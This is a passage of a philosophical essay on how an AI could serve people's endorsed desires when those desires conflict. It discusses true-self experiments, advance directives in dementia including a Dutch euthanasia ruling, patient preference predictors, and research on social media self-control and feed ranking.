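People who want to lose a desire usually have a reason. Greenspan recalls that when she smoked, she was troubled by the ill effects of smoking, not by being a smoker as such. She would have been satisfied to give up the habit and keep the desire. Similarly, the violinist is conflicted about her desire for admiration because she wants to play well and doesn't want to be miserable. Perhaps all second-order conflicts are conflicts between first-order desires, described at a higher level.

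The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) identifies a problem with this view. A desire for something only as a means is just a desire for the end plus a belief about how to get it, so it is only as strong as the desire for the end. Suppose an addict wants heroin with strength 10 and health with strength 7. He wishes to lose the craving for the sake of his health, so that wish has strength 7. But his concern for his health also gets in the way of using heroin, so he should wish to lose that concern with strength 10. On this account, his stronger wish would be to stop caring about his health, which is the opposite of the wish that makes him an unwilling addict.

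A reader replied in the comments that people who give in to temptation may still want health more, and that something other than their strongest desire determines what they do. If health has strength 12, the second-order desires come out in the right order. The post's author thought this misdescribed ordinary temptation, in which someone eats the pizza against their better judgement because they want it more than the things that count against it, and wishes they didn't. The author added that second-order desires would have no role on the reader's account. This is an objection only for people who need second-order desires to have a role, which includes anyone who wants an AI to serve endorsed desires.

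The post suggests that the addict's wish to lose his craving depends on his caring about health and other goods. If he stopped caring about them, the wish would lapse, but until then it has a strength of its own. This seems closer to how people think about their desires, and it would require an AI to track what each wish depends on. If the architect wants to be less ambitious for the sake of her marriage, and the marriage ends, the AI should stop trying to curb her ambition.

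Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, reaches a reductive conclusion by a different argument. He argues that anyone who has a non-instrumental desire to desire something must already have the first-order deliberative desire they wish for, so the difference between the two is merely verbal. On this view, if the architect wants, for its own sake, to want success, she already wants success in the sense that matters when she deliberates, and the top level of her conflict would not be distinct from the first-order level.

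If either reduction holds in general, there is no separate gap about endorsement. The architect wants more than she can have, and the AI must trade off her desires as it would anyone's. But the instrumental version also undermines the target of serving endorsed values. If second-order desires only repeat the strengths of first-order ones, asking what people endorse adds nothing to asking what they want. The AI would then supply drugs to an addict whose craving is stronger than his concern for his health, which the target was supposed to prevent. A defender of the target therefore needs some second-order desires to have strength of their own, and those desires can conflict with each other.

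The reduction still seems right about a large part of most such conflicts, and an AI could try to find out how large. It might ask the architect whether she would still want to lose her ambition if she slept well and was home by six. If not, her problem is the hours, and the AI can look for a version of the partnership that leaves her weekends free. If she says she would, because ambition makes her rank her friends by their success, then no change to her schedule would resolve that part of the conflict.

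The architect may also want her ambition to be weaker without wanting to lose it entirely. The blogger mentions wanting a stronger desire to write philosophy papers, without wanting to lose every desire to do other things. If the architect wants about half the ambition she has, her wish to keep it and her wish to be rid of it may be parts of one consistent wish. The AI could serve that wish by helping her enter one competition a year and decline the others.

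After all this, she may still have two conflicting desires about her ambition, neither of which rests on anything else. An AI could assign each a strength and add them up, or leave the conflict unresolved. Her friends would probably tell her instead that one of the desires isn't really her.

### The experiments on the true self

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied this kind of judgement in a 2014 paper, *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In their first experiment, 130 people read short stories about someone who had changed for the better or the worse, such as a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Other stories described neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people,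 or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was good.

The second experiment had 201 participants and used changes that liberals and conservatives disagree about. In one story an atheist became religious, and in another someone who had denied global warming began to support the environment. Both groups were more inclined to attribute a change to the person's true self when it matched their own values.

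In the third experiment, the conflict was within one person. Knobe describes the story's two versions in a 2013 talk, *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*. In one, Mark is a secular humanist who travels the world teaching that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaching people to overcome their prejudice. But he feels disgust toward gay people, and openly treats this as a personal struggle. In the other, Mark is an evangelical Christian who preaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people to resist it, but he is attracted to men. Participants said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

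The overwhelming majority of liberals thought the humanist's belief was part of his true self, but they tended to think the Christian's true self lay in his attraction. Conservatives thought the humanist had picked up his belief from a politically correct culture and that his disgust came from his true self, but that the Christian's belief was truly his own. Both groups placed the true self on whichever side they thought good, rather than consistently favouring reflection or feeling.

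In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) tested whether this affects what people think someone values. They gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels a pull toward equality and acts on it. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull. On Lewis's definition, he does not value what he is drawn to in either story, because he does not desire to desire it.

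The students rated four statements from 1 for strong agreement to 9 for strong disagreement, so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Statement about Jim | Drawn to equality | Drawn to discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He values it despite his conscious beliefs | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

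The students gave similar answers about Jim's feelings and beliefs in both stories, so they had not misunderstood his psychology. Their answers about what he values differed between the stories, and only their ratings of his true self statistically accounted for this difference. With 54 students, the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, which Newman and colleagues had set out to replicate from earlier work.

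Neither Jim nor Mark is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. Jim has taken a side, and observers still tend to overrule him when they think his side is bad. They could probably read their own values into the architect even more easily, because she has not taken a side. Someone who admires great careers could conclude that her ambition is the real her, and someone who thinks careers are hollow could conclude that her tiredness is.

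An observer with no view about careers might not be impartial either. Knobe holds that philosophers testing the role of second-order desires should avoid cases like Sandra's craving for heroin or her aversion to it, where people already think the desire she rejects is bad or good. His case of the undergraduate torn between two majors is meant to be neutral. She stays up at night reading about the subject she is drawn to and always concludes on reflection that this is a mistake, but most people still think the pull is more truly hers. Knobe gives no figures for this case, so it is unclear how strong the preference is. If it is common, observers with no opinion about the architect's career might still favour whichever side looked more spontaneous.

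### Replications and replies

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two experiments in a preregistered study of 803 Americans. Participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 out of four bad ones and 1.46 neutral ones. This effect was about half the size of the original. But participants also attributed bad changes to the true self more often than to the surface self. In the story about a boss, more people chose the true self when he changed for the worse (233) than when he changed for the better (180).

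The political effect was much larger than in 2014. These are the average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far a change came from the emergence of the person's true self:

| Raters | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Lee and Feldman's replication as the only one of the 2014 paper and records it as successful. But Lee and Feldman left out the third experiment, partly because it involves religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. That experiment, which uses the story of Mark, is the closest of the three to the architect's case, so the best-supported findings are about people who change, not people in conflict.

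In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that even misanthropes tended to believe in a good true self. They measured how little faith 280 Americans had in other people. Misanthropy did affect participants' predictions about whether someone who had changed would go back to their old ways. A second study found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

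The same preference for the good appears in judgements about things that have no desires. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, told 234 people about a band, a scientific paper, a nation, a university or a conference that got better or worse. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it was no longer the same thing averaged 5.67 when it got worse and 4.99 when it got better. In a follow-up with 244 people, conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that an organisation had lost its identity when it became more liberal, and less likely when it became more conservative. Since people reason this way about bands and universities, they are probably not drawing on any special insight into minds when they reason this way about a person.

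Some people still think there is a true self to find. One contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion, proposes looking for it in whatever makes a person's life seem deeply meaningful to them, by asking them or listening to their deathbed regrets. This method would at least rely on the person's judgement and not the observer's. It might not help the architect, because she could find her best buildings and her free summers equally meaningful.

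### If raters or a trained model choose

Suppose a developer pays people to read descriptions of divided users and say what each user really wants, then trains a model on the answers. The model would learn about both the users and the raters, and its output would not separate the two. Lee and Feldman's figures show how much the choice of raters could matter. When their liberals and conservatives are pooled, changes toward liberal values get an average rating of 5.92 and changes toward conservative values get 5.49. If the sample had contained 414 conservatives and 218 liberals, with each group's average ratings unchanged, the order would reverse, to 5.76 and 6.03, even though the people in the stories were the same.

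Recruiting equal numbers from each side would stop one group from outvoting the other, but the result would still be an average of the raters' values. Recruiting in more countries would not be enough either, since people in all four countries that De Freitas and Sarkissian's team studied favour the side they consider good. More information about each user might help in practice, but the students who read about Jim already knew what he believed, felt and wished, and they still answered according to their own values.

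Prejudice can affect these judgements too. Cullen found in *When do circumstances excuse?* that highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to attribute a sexual encounter between two men to something other than the men's own agency, such as stress. Raters like these could teach a model to discount a gay user's desires as products of circumstance. People might also not believe that everyone has a good true self. A reply to critics at Cognition and Culture suggests that people might see psychopaths, and perhaps racial outgroups, as bad deep down.

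A developer could reduce the problem by asking raters to predict whether the architect will try to revive her ambition the next time it fades, or whether she will be glad of the partnership after a year, rather than to say what she wants deep down. The raters' opinions would influence these predictions too, as misanthropy did in the study of relapse. But unlike a judgment about her true self, a prediction can be checked against what the architect later does and says, so the developer could correct the model where it was wrong.

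Some readers will be glad that the raters overrule Jim, because they don't want an AI to help him discriminate. A developer can get that result with an explicit rule against helping people wrong others, without pretending that Jim values equality. People could then criticize the rule as a moral rule. Lewis's theory was appealing partly because the AI would need no separate moral theory, and raters who fill the gaps with their own values would add one without saying so. A rule against wronging others wouldn't settle the architect's case, since neither of her options wrongs anyone, and the raters would have little to go on except their own opinion of long hours.

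## A person with dementia whose earlier wishes conflict with present ones

An AI that cannot tell what the architect wants can wait for her to make up her mind. But some people who once held firm views about their desires can no longer form any. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a middle-aged woman with Alzheimer's disease. She opened her mystery novels at a different place each day, kept painting the same picture, and struck the medical student who visited her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposed that, while she was still well, she had signed an advance directive (instructions for her later care) refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

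When Margo was younger, she rejected in advance the desires she now has. She now enjoys things and wants more of them, but she may have no view about which desires to have. None of the defaults considered so far includes a rule for how long a rejection lasts. First-order fallback gives her wish to carry on no weight if the old rejection still stands, but full weight if the rejection lapsed when she lost the ability to renew it. Exclusion disregards the wish in both cases, as it does an infant's.

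### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with a child's dolls and a wooden boat that a sailor loved. Giving the child her dolls does her no good once she has grown up and stopped enjoying them, but it makes sense to look after the boat for the sailor's sake, even after he has died.

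On this view, Margo's wish not to live with dementia is like the sailor's wish for his boat, and her doctors can fulfil it even though she has forgotten it. Dworkin also held that she cannot form a new critical interest to replace it, because that requires a sense of her life as a whole, which she has lost. Her old critical interests are therefore still her most important ones.

Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. Margo's doctors have a cheerful patient in front of them, and it is too late to do anything for the woman who signed the directive. The boat example partly answers this objection, since it shows that people can act for the sake of a past wish. But the sailor loses nothing by keeping the boat, whereas Margo may die if her doctors follow the directive. Dresser also suggested that so great a psychological change might leave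 a different person in the same body. If so, the directive has no more authority over Margo than a stranger's would, and the conflict is between two people rather than within one person's attitudes.

Dresser also doubted that healthy people know enough about dementia to give good instructions about it. This matters on Lewis's theory of value, which depends on the attitude someone would have after vividly imagining the life in question. If the younger Margo pictured only humiliation, she left out the afternoons she now spends painting. Dworkin's description of her as happy may also mislead, because, according to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he leaves out the early stages of her illness, which may have brought confusion, anxiety and fear.

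Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputed two of Dworkin's premises: that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and that they no longer have the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin defined that capacity as the ability to act out of genuine preference, conviction or a sense of self. Jaworska pointed out that this definition combines having convictions with being able to act on them, and that illness can take away the ability to act but leave the convictions. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care deeply about her family but forget too much to arrange a visit. Someone else can arrange it for her. If she once prized independence above everything and refused life with dementia for that reason, but now cares about her family and no longer cares about independence, Jaworska would let her present values govern.

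In a case like that, the woman still has an attitude, though it has changed. An AI that took her diagnosis as proof that she no longer forms attitudes would overlook what she now values. But the argument applies to Margo only if she still values something, and enjoying a sandwich or a picture is not enough to show that she does.

In the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska gives a different argument for patients who no longer value anything. The earlier self has an interest in the integrity of her life story, but a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. Because the present self's survival is at stake, Jaworska concludes that it should take priority, even over a serious earlier interest. Her argument relies on weighting interests across time, and it makes a good case for giving Margo the antibiotics. It would be less persuasive if the treatment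 were painful and Margo could not understand why people were hurting her.

### The Dutch case of 2016

On 22 April 2016 a doctor specialising in elderly care ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Pans (2022) summarises the facts. The woman had recently moved into a nursing home, where she was confused, angry and afraid, cried a great deal and wandered at night. She had signed requests for euthanasia in 2012 and 2015. Her wish to die came and went, and she could no longer express it well. The doctor did not discuss it with her and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. When the doctor gave the injection, the woman rose up, either in resistance or because it startled her.

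Her written requests did not clearly cover her situation. In 2012 she asked to receive euthanasia while she was "still somewhat" competent but could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she asked to receive it when she herself thought the time was right. That request depended on an attitude she expected to form later, but by 2016 her illness prevented her from forming it.

A review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, and prosecutors charged her with murder. In 2019, the district court in The Hague disagreed with the committee. It found the written request clear enough and held that the doctor did not have to verify the patient's wish to die at the time. The Procurator General then took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify whether a doctor may act on a written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will.

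The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held in April that a doctor may act on an earlier request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia, if all the usual statutory requirements are met. The patient must have specifically requested euthanasia in case advanced dementia left them unable to express their will. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended, as well as its wording. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, which can be true even without another illness, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one. A doctor who expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour may have grounds to give medication beforehand. On this basis, the Court found no error in the district court's decision that the doctor in the case had acted with due care.

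What a patient now says or does can still prevent euthanasia, for example if her behaviour shows that her actual condition is not the one described in her request. If she had asked to die once she was miserable in a nursing home, but turned out to like it there, her contentment would be evidence that the condition she set had not been met. The Court did not describe such behaviour as a new decision that replaces the old one. Her earlier attitude therefore keeps its authority, and her present behaviour helps determine whether it applies.

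In *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw*, Cardinal Eijk asks on behalf of the Dutch bishops whether a declaration signed years earlier still expresses the patient's actual will. It is doubtful that the patient in this case had a settled will for it to express. The stronger ground for the ruling is that she had once given instructions and was now suffering terribly. Her earlier instructions and her present condition both supported euthanasia, but in Margo's case the two would conflict. A doctor in the Netherlands could not lawfully give Margo euthanasia while she was happy, however clearly she had asked for it.

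### The order of defaults in law

Courts and hospitals need rules for the many patients who cannot decide and whose wishes are less well documented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the orthodox order of standards. If the patient left relevant instructions, the decision-maker should follow them. If not, the decision-maker should use substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would have chosen in the circumstances if able to choose. If there is too little evidence for that, or the patient was never competent, the decision-maker should do what is in the patient's best interests. People have usually understood best interests in generic terms, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

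So a known attitude comes first, then a predicted one, and then what is good for people in general. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. A model might help answer the question, but Dresser disagrees with Dworkin about the moral claim, and better predictions would not resolve that disagreement.

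*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains that if a patient has not named anyone to make decisions, most US states direct doctors to a relative chosen from a fixed hierarchy and instruct that relative to use substituted judgment. The decision can then depend heavily on the standard of proof, as the 1990 *Cruzan* case shows. Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. The US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted it stopped. Under such a demanding standard, treatment continues when the evidence is insufficient, even if the patient would probably have chosen to stop.

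In England, section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how anyone decides what is in an incapacitated person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, in particular any relevant written statement the person made while competent. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision, encourage the person to take part as far as possible, and consult carers and others where practicable. The Act does not rank past wishes above present ones or the reverse.

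This suits someone like Margo better than the orthodox order, which has no obvious place for her present enjoyment once a directive exists. It also allows two conscientious doctors to weigh the same facts and reach opposite answers. English law makes an exception for a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment, which is binding whatever doctors think is in the person's best interests. But the decision stops being valid if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision, and the Act does not expressly limit this to things they did while competent. It is hard to say whether painting happily every day is inconsistent with refusing antibiotics.

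### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment is only as accurate as the decision-maker's prediction of what the patient would want. The main systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

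Dementia makes it harder to predict which treatments a patient would want. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's accuracy figures as 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for scenarios about dementia. Tossing a coin to guess whether a patient wants a treatment would be right 50% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

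Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions with a simple rule. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than most. Even so, people who had known the patient for years did no better than a rule that used only the patient's prognosis.

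Some of the surrogates' errors may occur because patients' preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Some surrogates may also not be trying to predict what the patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using prediction software, and the other five said they would not use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

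### A model trained on the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would use surveys to estimate what people of a similar age, sex and background want. Critics objected that such a prediction would not rest on the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on material from the individual patient, which could include medical records, emails, blog posts, and answers the patient gave to questions about treatment while competent.

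The model would predict which treatments the patient would want, how strongly, and with how much certainty. It would also predict what Earp and colleagues call second-order preferences, but by this they mean preferences about how others make the decision, such as how much to involve the family. A patient can have such preferences without having any view about which desires to have.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had completed and formally tested the full proposal by April 2026. The nearest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland but no personal writings. Its models were up to 70.6% accurate at predicting whether people would want resuscitation, and did better than the people's partners.

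Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested a language model with 15 competent adults. The participants described their values and decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, then saw the model's recommendation and its reasons. The model matched their original choice in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%. Guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. In nine more cases, participants had chosen the opposite but, after reading the recommendation, said it was what they wanted. Sim and colleagues include these nine in the 86.7% agreement they report.

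Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which models given long interviews reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. They suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's figure is a ratio, so if people repeated 80% of their own answers, a model at 85% of that level would match only 68%. The survey questions were not about treatment, so a medical version could still do better than relatives, but the comparison is less impressive than the 85% figure suggests.

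Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if a patient's writings reveal what she wanted, because the family would do better to read them, with their dates and context. If the writings don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, and the family may mistake the result for her view. Marchegiani imagines Alice, whose messages mostly repeat her church's opposition to withdrawing life support, though she has recently confided doubts to a friend. A model trained on all the messages would probably favour the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead have software retrieve her actual statements on both sides and leave the family and doctors to interpret them.

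The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because evidence can be relevant without settling the question. A man may never have mentioned dialysis but have written for years about putting up with pain to see his grandchildren. Relatives often infer from this kind of evidence that someone would accept a treatment he never discussed. Retrieving what he wrote still seems the better starting point, since his family can see how far the inference goes beyond it. Retrieval would also help with unusual patients. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated people answering a survey on distrust of health care avoided extreme answers and varied less than real people. A model of that kind would be most likely to make mistakes about patients with extreme views on medicine.

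### Whether prediction recovers an attitude or invents one

If the man had messaged his sister that he would refuse dialysis, a model that found the message would recover an attitude he had. If he had never considered dialysis but would reliably have accepted it when asked, the model would be predicting an attitude he never formed, and its prediction could still be right or wrong. But if his answer would have depended on which doctor asked and how, there would be no attitude for the model to recover, and reporting that he would "probably accept" would present an invented attitude as an uncertain fact.

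A model's output can't show which of these is true, because a change of wording can alter its answer even when the patient's view was firm. Researchers could study this by asking competent volunteers the same question in several ways, some weeks apart, and checking whether the model is least certain about the people whose answers vary. The nine changes of mind in Sim and colleagues' study are a reason to interpret such tests cautiously. The participants may have learned something from the model's reasons, or its fluent explanation may have produced the agreement it was supposed to predict. In either case, a patient with advanced dementia can't correct the model.

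The usual test also doesn't measure what Earp and colleagues want the predictor to do, which is to identify treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led to a different choice. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles made them refuse intravenous drugs. This aim is close to predicting the preferences a patient would hold on reflection. But the test compares predictions with the choices people state, so a prediction that correctly discounted the fear would be scored as wrong. To test this aim, researchers would have to ask volunteers which of their choices they endorse.

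Prediction is most useful when a patient had an attitude but left it unrecorded. It helps much less with Margo, whose earlier attitude is in writing. A model trained on her old letters would probably reproduce her directive, while one trained on recordings of her present life might predict that she would want the antibiotics. Asking what she would choose if she regained her capacity does not settle the question either, because it is unclear whether she would then judge by her old convictions or by the memory of having been happy. Choosing the training data would amount to choosing between Dworkin and Dresser, and her doctors should make that choice openly. The better choice is to treat the pneumonia, since death cannot be undone and she is enjoying her life. The justification should be that survival matters more to her now than the shape of her life story, not that a model has shown she consents.

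## Social media users who wish they used it less

Unlike Margo, most social media users can say what they think of their own desires, but the companies seldom ask them. A social media feed is a list of posts that a program picks for each user, usually by predicting which ones the user will click on, watch or reply to. Such a program responds to first-order desires as they appear in behaviour. It treats someone who is glad they spent an hour on Instagram the same as someone who regrets it.

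### The experiment on digital addiction

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they spent in each of their other apps. The results cover how much the 1,933 people who finished the study used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps.

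Participants first said how they felt about their smartphone use. About 42% thought they used their phones the right amount and 0.5% too little, which leaves about 57% who thought they used them too much. Those people wanted, on average, to cut their use by 34%.

These answers fall short of second-order desires. A man can want to spend less time on Facebook because he has a baby to look after, and not mind that he likes Facebook. In the next part of the experiment, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app, with changes taking effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on their version of the tool, people could then get more time immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Someone who sets a limit on Monday wants her desire for another half-hour on Tuesday not to move her, which is very nearly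 a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% of those with the tool set at least one below their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. They spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on the six kinds of app than people without the tool, though about 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, but about four in ten would have given up nothing.

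For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow.

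To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, they built a model of a person who plans in advance and then gives in to temptation. When planning, the person expects to get utility *u* from spending *x* minutes on the apps. When using them, the person chooses as if the utility were *u* + γ*x*, where γ is the strength of the temptation. Past use also makes the apps more appealing later. Setting γ to zero in the model reduces use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of initial use. This is more than twice the effect of the limit tool, because without temptation the habit also weakens.

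The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand, and the data come from the first months of the pandemic and from a sample that was not typical of American adults. The estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to be more representative. It is also an average, and the effect varied widely among participants. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect of self-control problems at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

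The 31% is the share of use beyond what people would have chosen in advance, which may include use they don't disown. The model treats the advance choice as the standard by definition. If a woman means to spend ten minutes online and ends up talking to an old school friend for an hour, the extra fifty minutes count as giving in to temptation, even though she may be delighted that she stayed.

### People who set no limits

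If an AI knew only that someone had set no limit, it could not tell whether they were content with their use of the apps, unaware of how much they used them, or undecided about it. The experiment gives some idea of how common each case is.

Many people are content with their phone use, but less firmly than the 42% suggests. If the people who received the tool resembled the whole sample, at least 31% of them said their phone use was about right but also set a limit that would have cut into it. Some may have wanted protection only from their worst days, since Allcott and colleagues counted a limit as binding even if it would have restricted use on only one day. Others may have formed a view only when they were guided through the settings during the survey. The survey also had no answer option for people who had never thought about the matter, so the 42% probably includes some who had no attitude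 until they were asked.

Lack of awareness seems to explain less. Participants with neither the tool nor the payment underestimated their future use by only 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. But Allcott and colleagues had just told them how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. People who never see such a figure may underestimate their use by much more.

Indecision is harder to measure. The limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because they kept extending the limits. Someone who extends her limit every night may have a steady wish to use it less but give in to temptation, like the unwilling addict, or she may be ambivalent and change her mind each night. The waiting times offer a way to tell these cases apart, because a person who still wants more time on Instagram after waiting 20 minutes is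 probably not just giving in to a passing urge.

Many people who say they use their phones too much don't have mixed feelings about them. Only 19% of participants thought their phones made their lives worse, and at least 38% thought they used their phones too much but didn't think their lives were worse for it. Like the architect who wants half the ambition she has, they want less of something they like, and an AI could help them by shortening their feeds.

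### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform can make its users worse off even if its only goal is to please them. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

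In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. After every post, the impulsive self may carry the user straight on to the next one, which happens with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self remains interested after each post with probability *q*, and while it is interested a post is worth *v* to it on average. Every post also costs *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. Once the reflective self has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until the impulsive self lets go. The expected length of a session, in posts, is

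1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and its expected value to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the posts a user sees while still interested, and the second covers those seen after losing interest. Both kinds of posts make the session longer, but the later ones lower its value.

Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1 for two users, Ruth and Owen. Ruth has *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, so on average she stays interested for ten posts and then leaves. Owen has *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 5/6, so on average he stays interested for five posts and then scrolls through another five.

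| | Ruth | Owen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts seen while interested | 10 | 5 |
| Posts seen after losing interest | 0 | 5 |
| Average session | 10 | 10 |
| Value to the reflective self | 20 | 5 |

A platform that goes by average session length can't tell them apart. If it finds posts that are harder to stop looking at and Owen's *p* rises to 0.9, his sessions grow to 14 posts and their value falls to 1, but the platform would record a success. If *p* rose above 10/11, the expected value would be negative and Owen would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users go "cold turkey".

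Suppose also that Owen wants to be rid of his urge to keep scrolling but has told nobody, while Ruth has never considered whether she wants to enjoy the feed. An AI using first-order fallback on their clicks would serve both as before. It would be right that Ruth has no attitude toward her desire, but would mistake Owen's unknown attitude for a missing one. Exclusion would close the feed to both, since neither has endorsed anything, and Ruth would lose 20 and Owen 5. If the AI knew Owen's view and helped him stop when his interest ran out, his sessions would be worth 10 instead of 5.

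Kleinberg and colleagues accept that things with impulsive appeal can be good for users. In one of their examples, posts that are harder to resist are also more valuable, and users gain from them up to a point, then start to lose. But they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. This assumption suits Owen, who agrees with it, but is less safe for someone like Knobe's undergraduate, who is torn between two subjects.

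### A feed ranked by what users say they want

One possible remedy is to ask people which posts they want and rank the feed by their answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

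The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They left readers feeling angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated Twitter's selection only slightly higher overall (0.06), and they rated its political tweets lower than the most recent political tweets (0.18).

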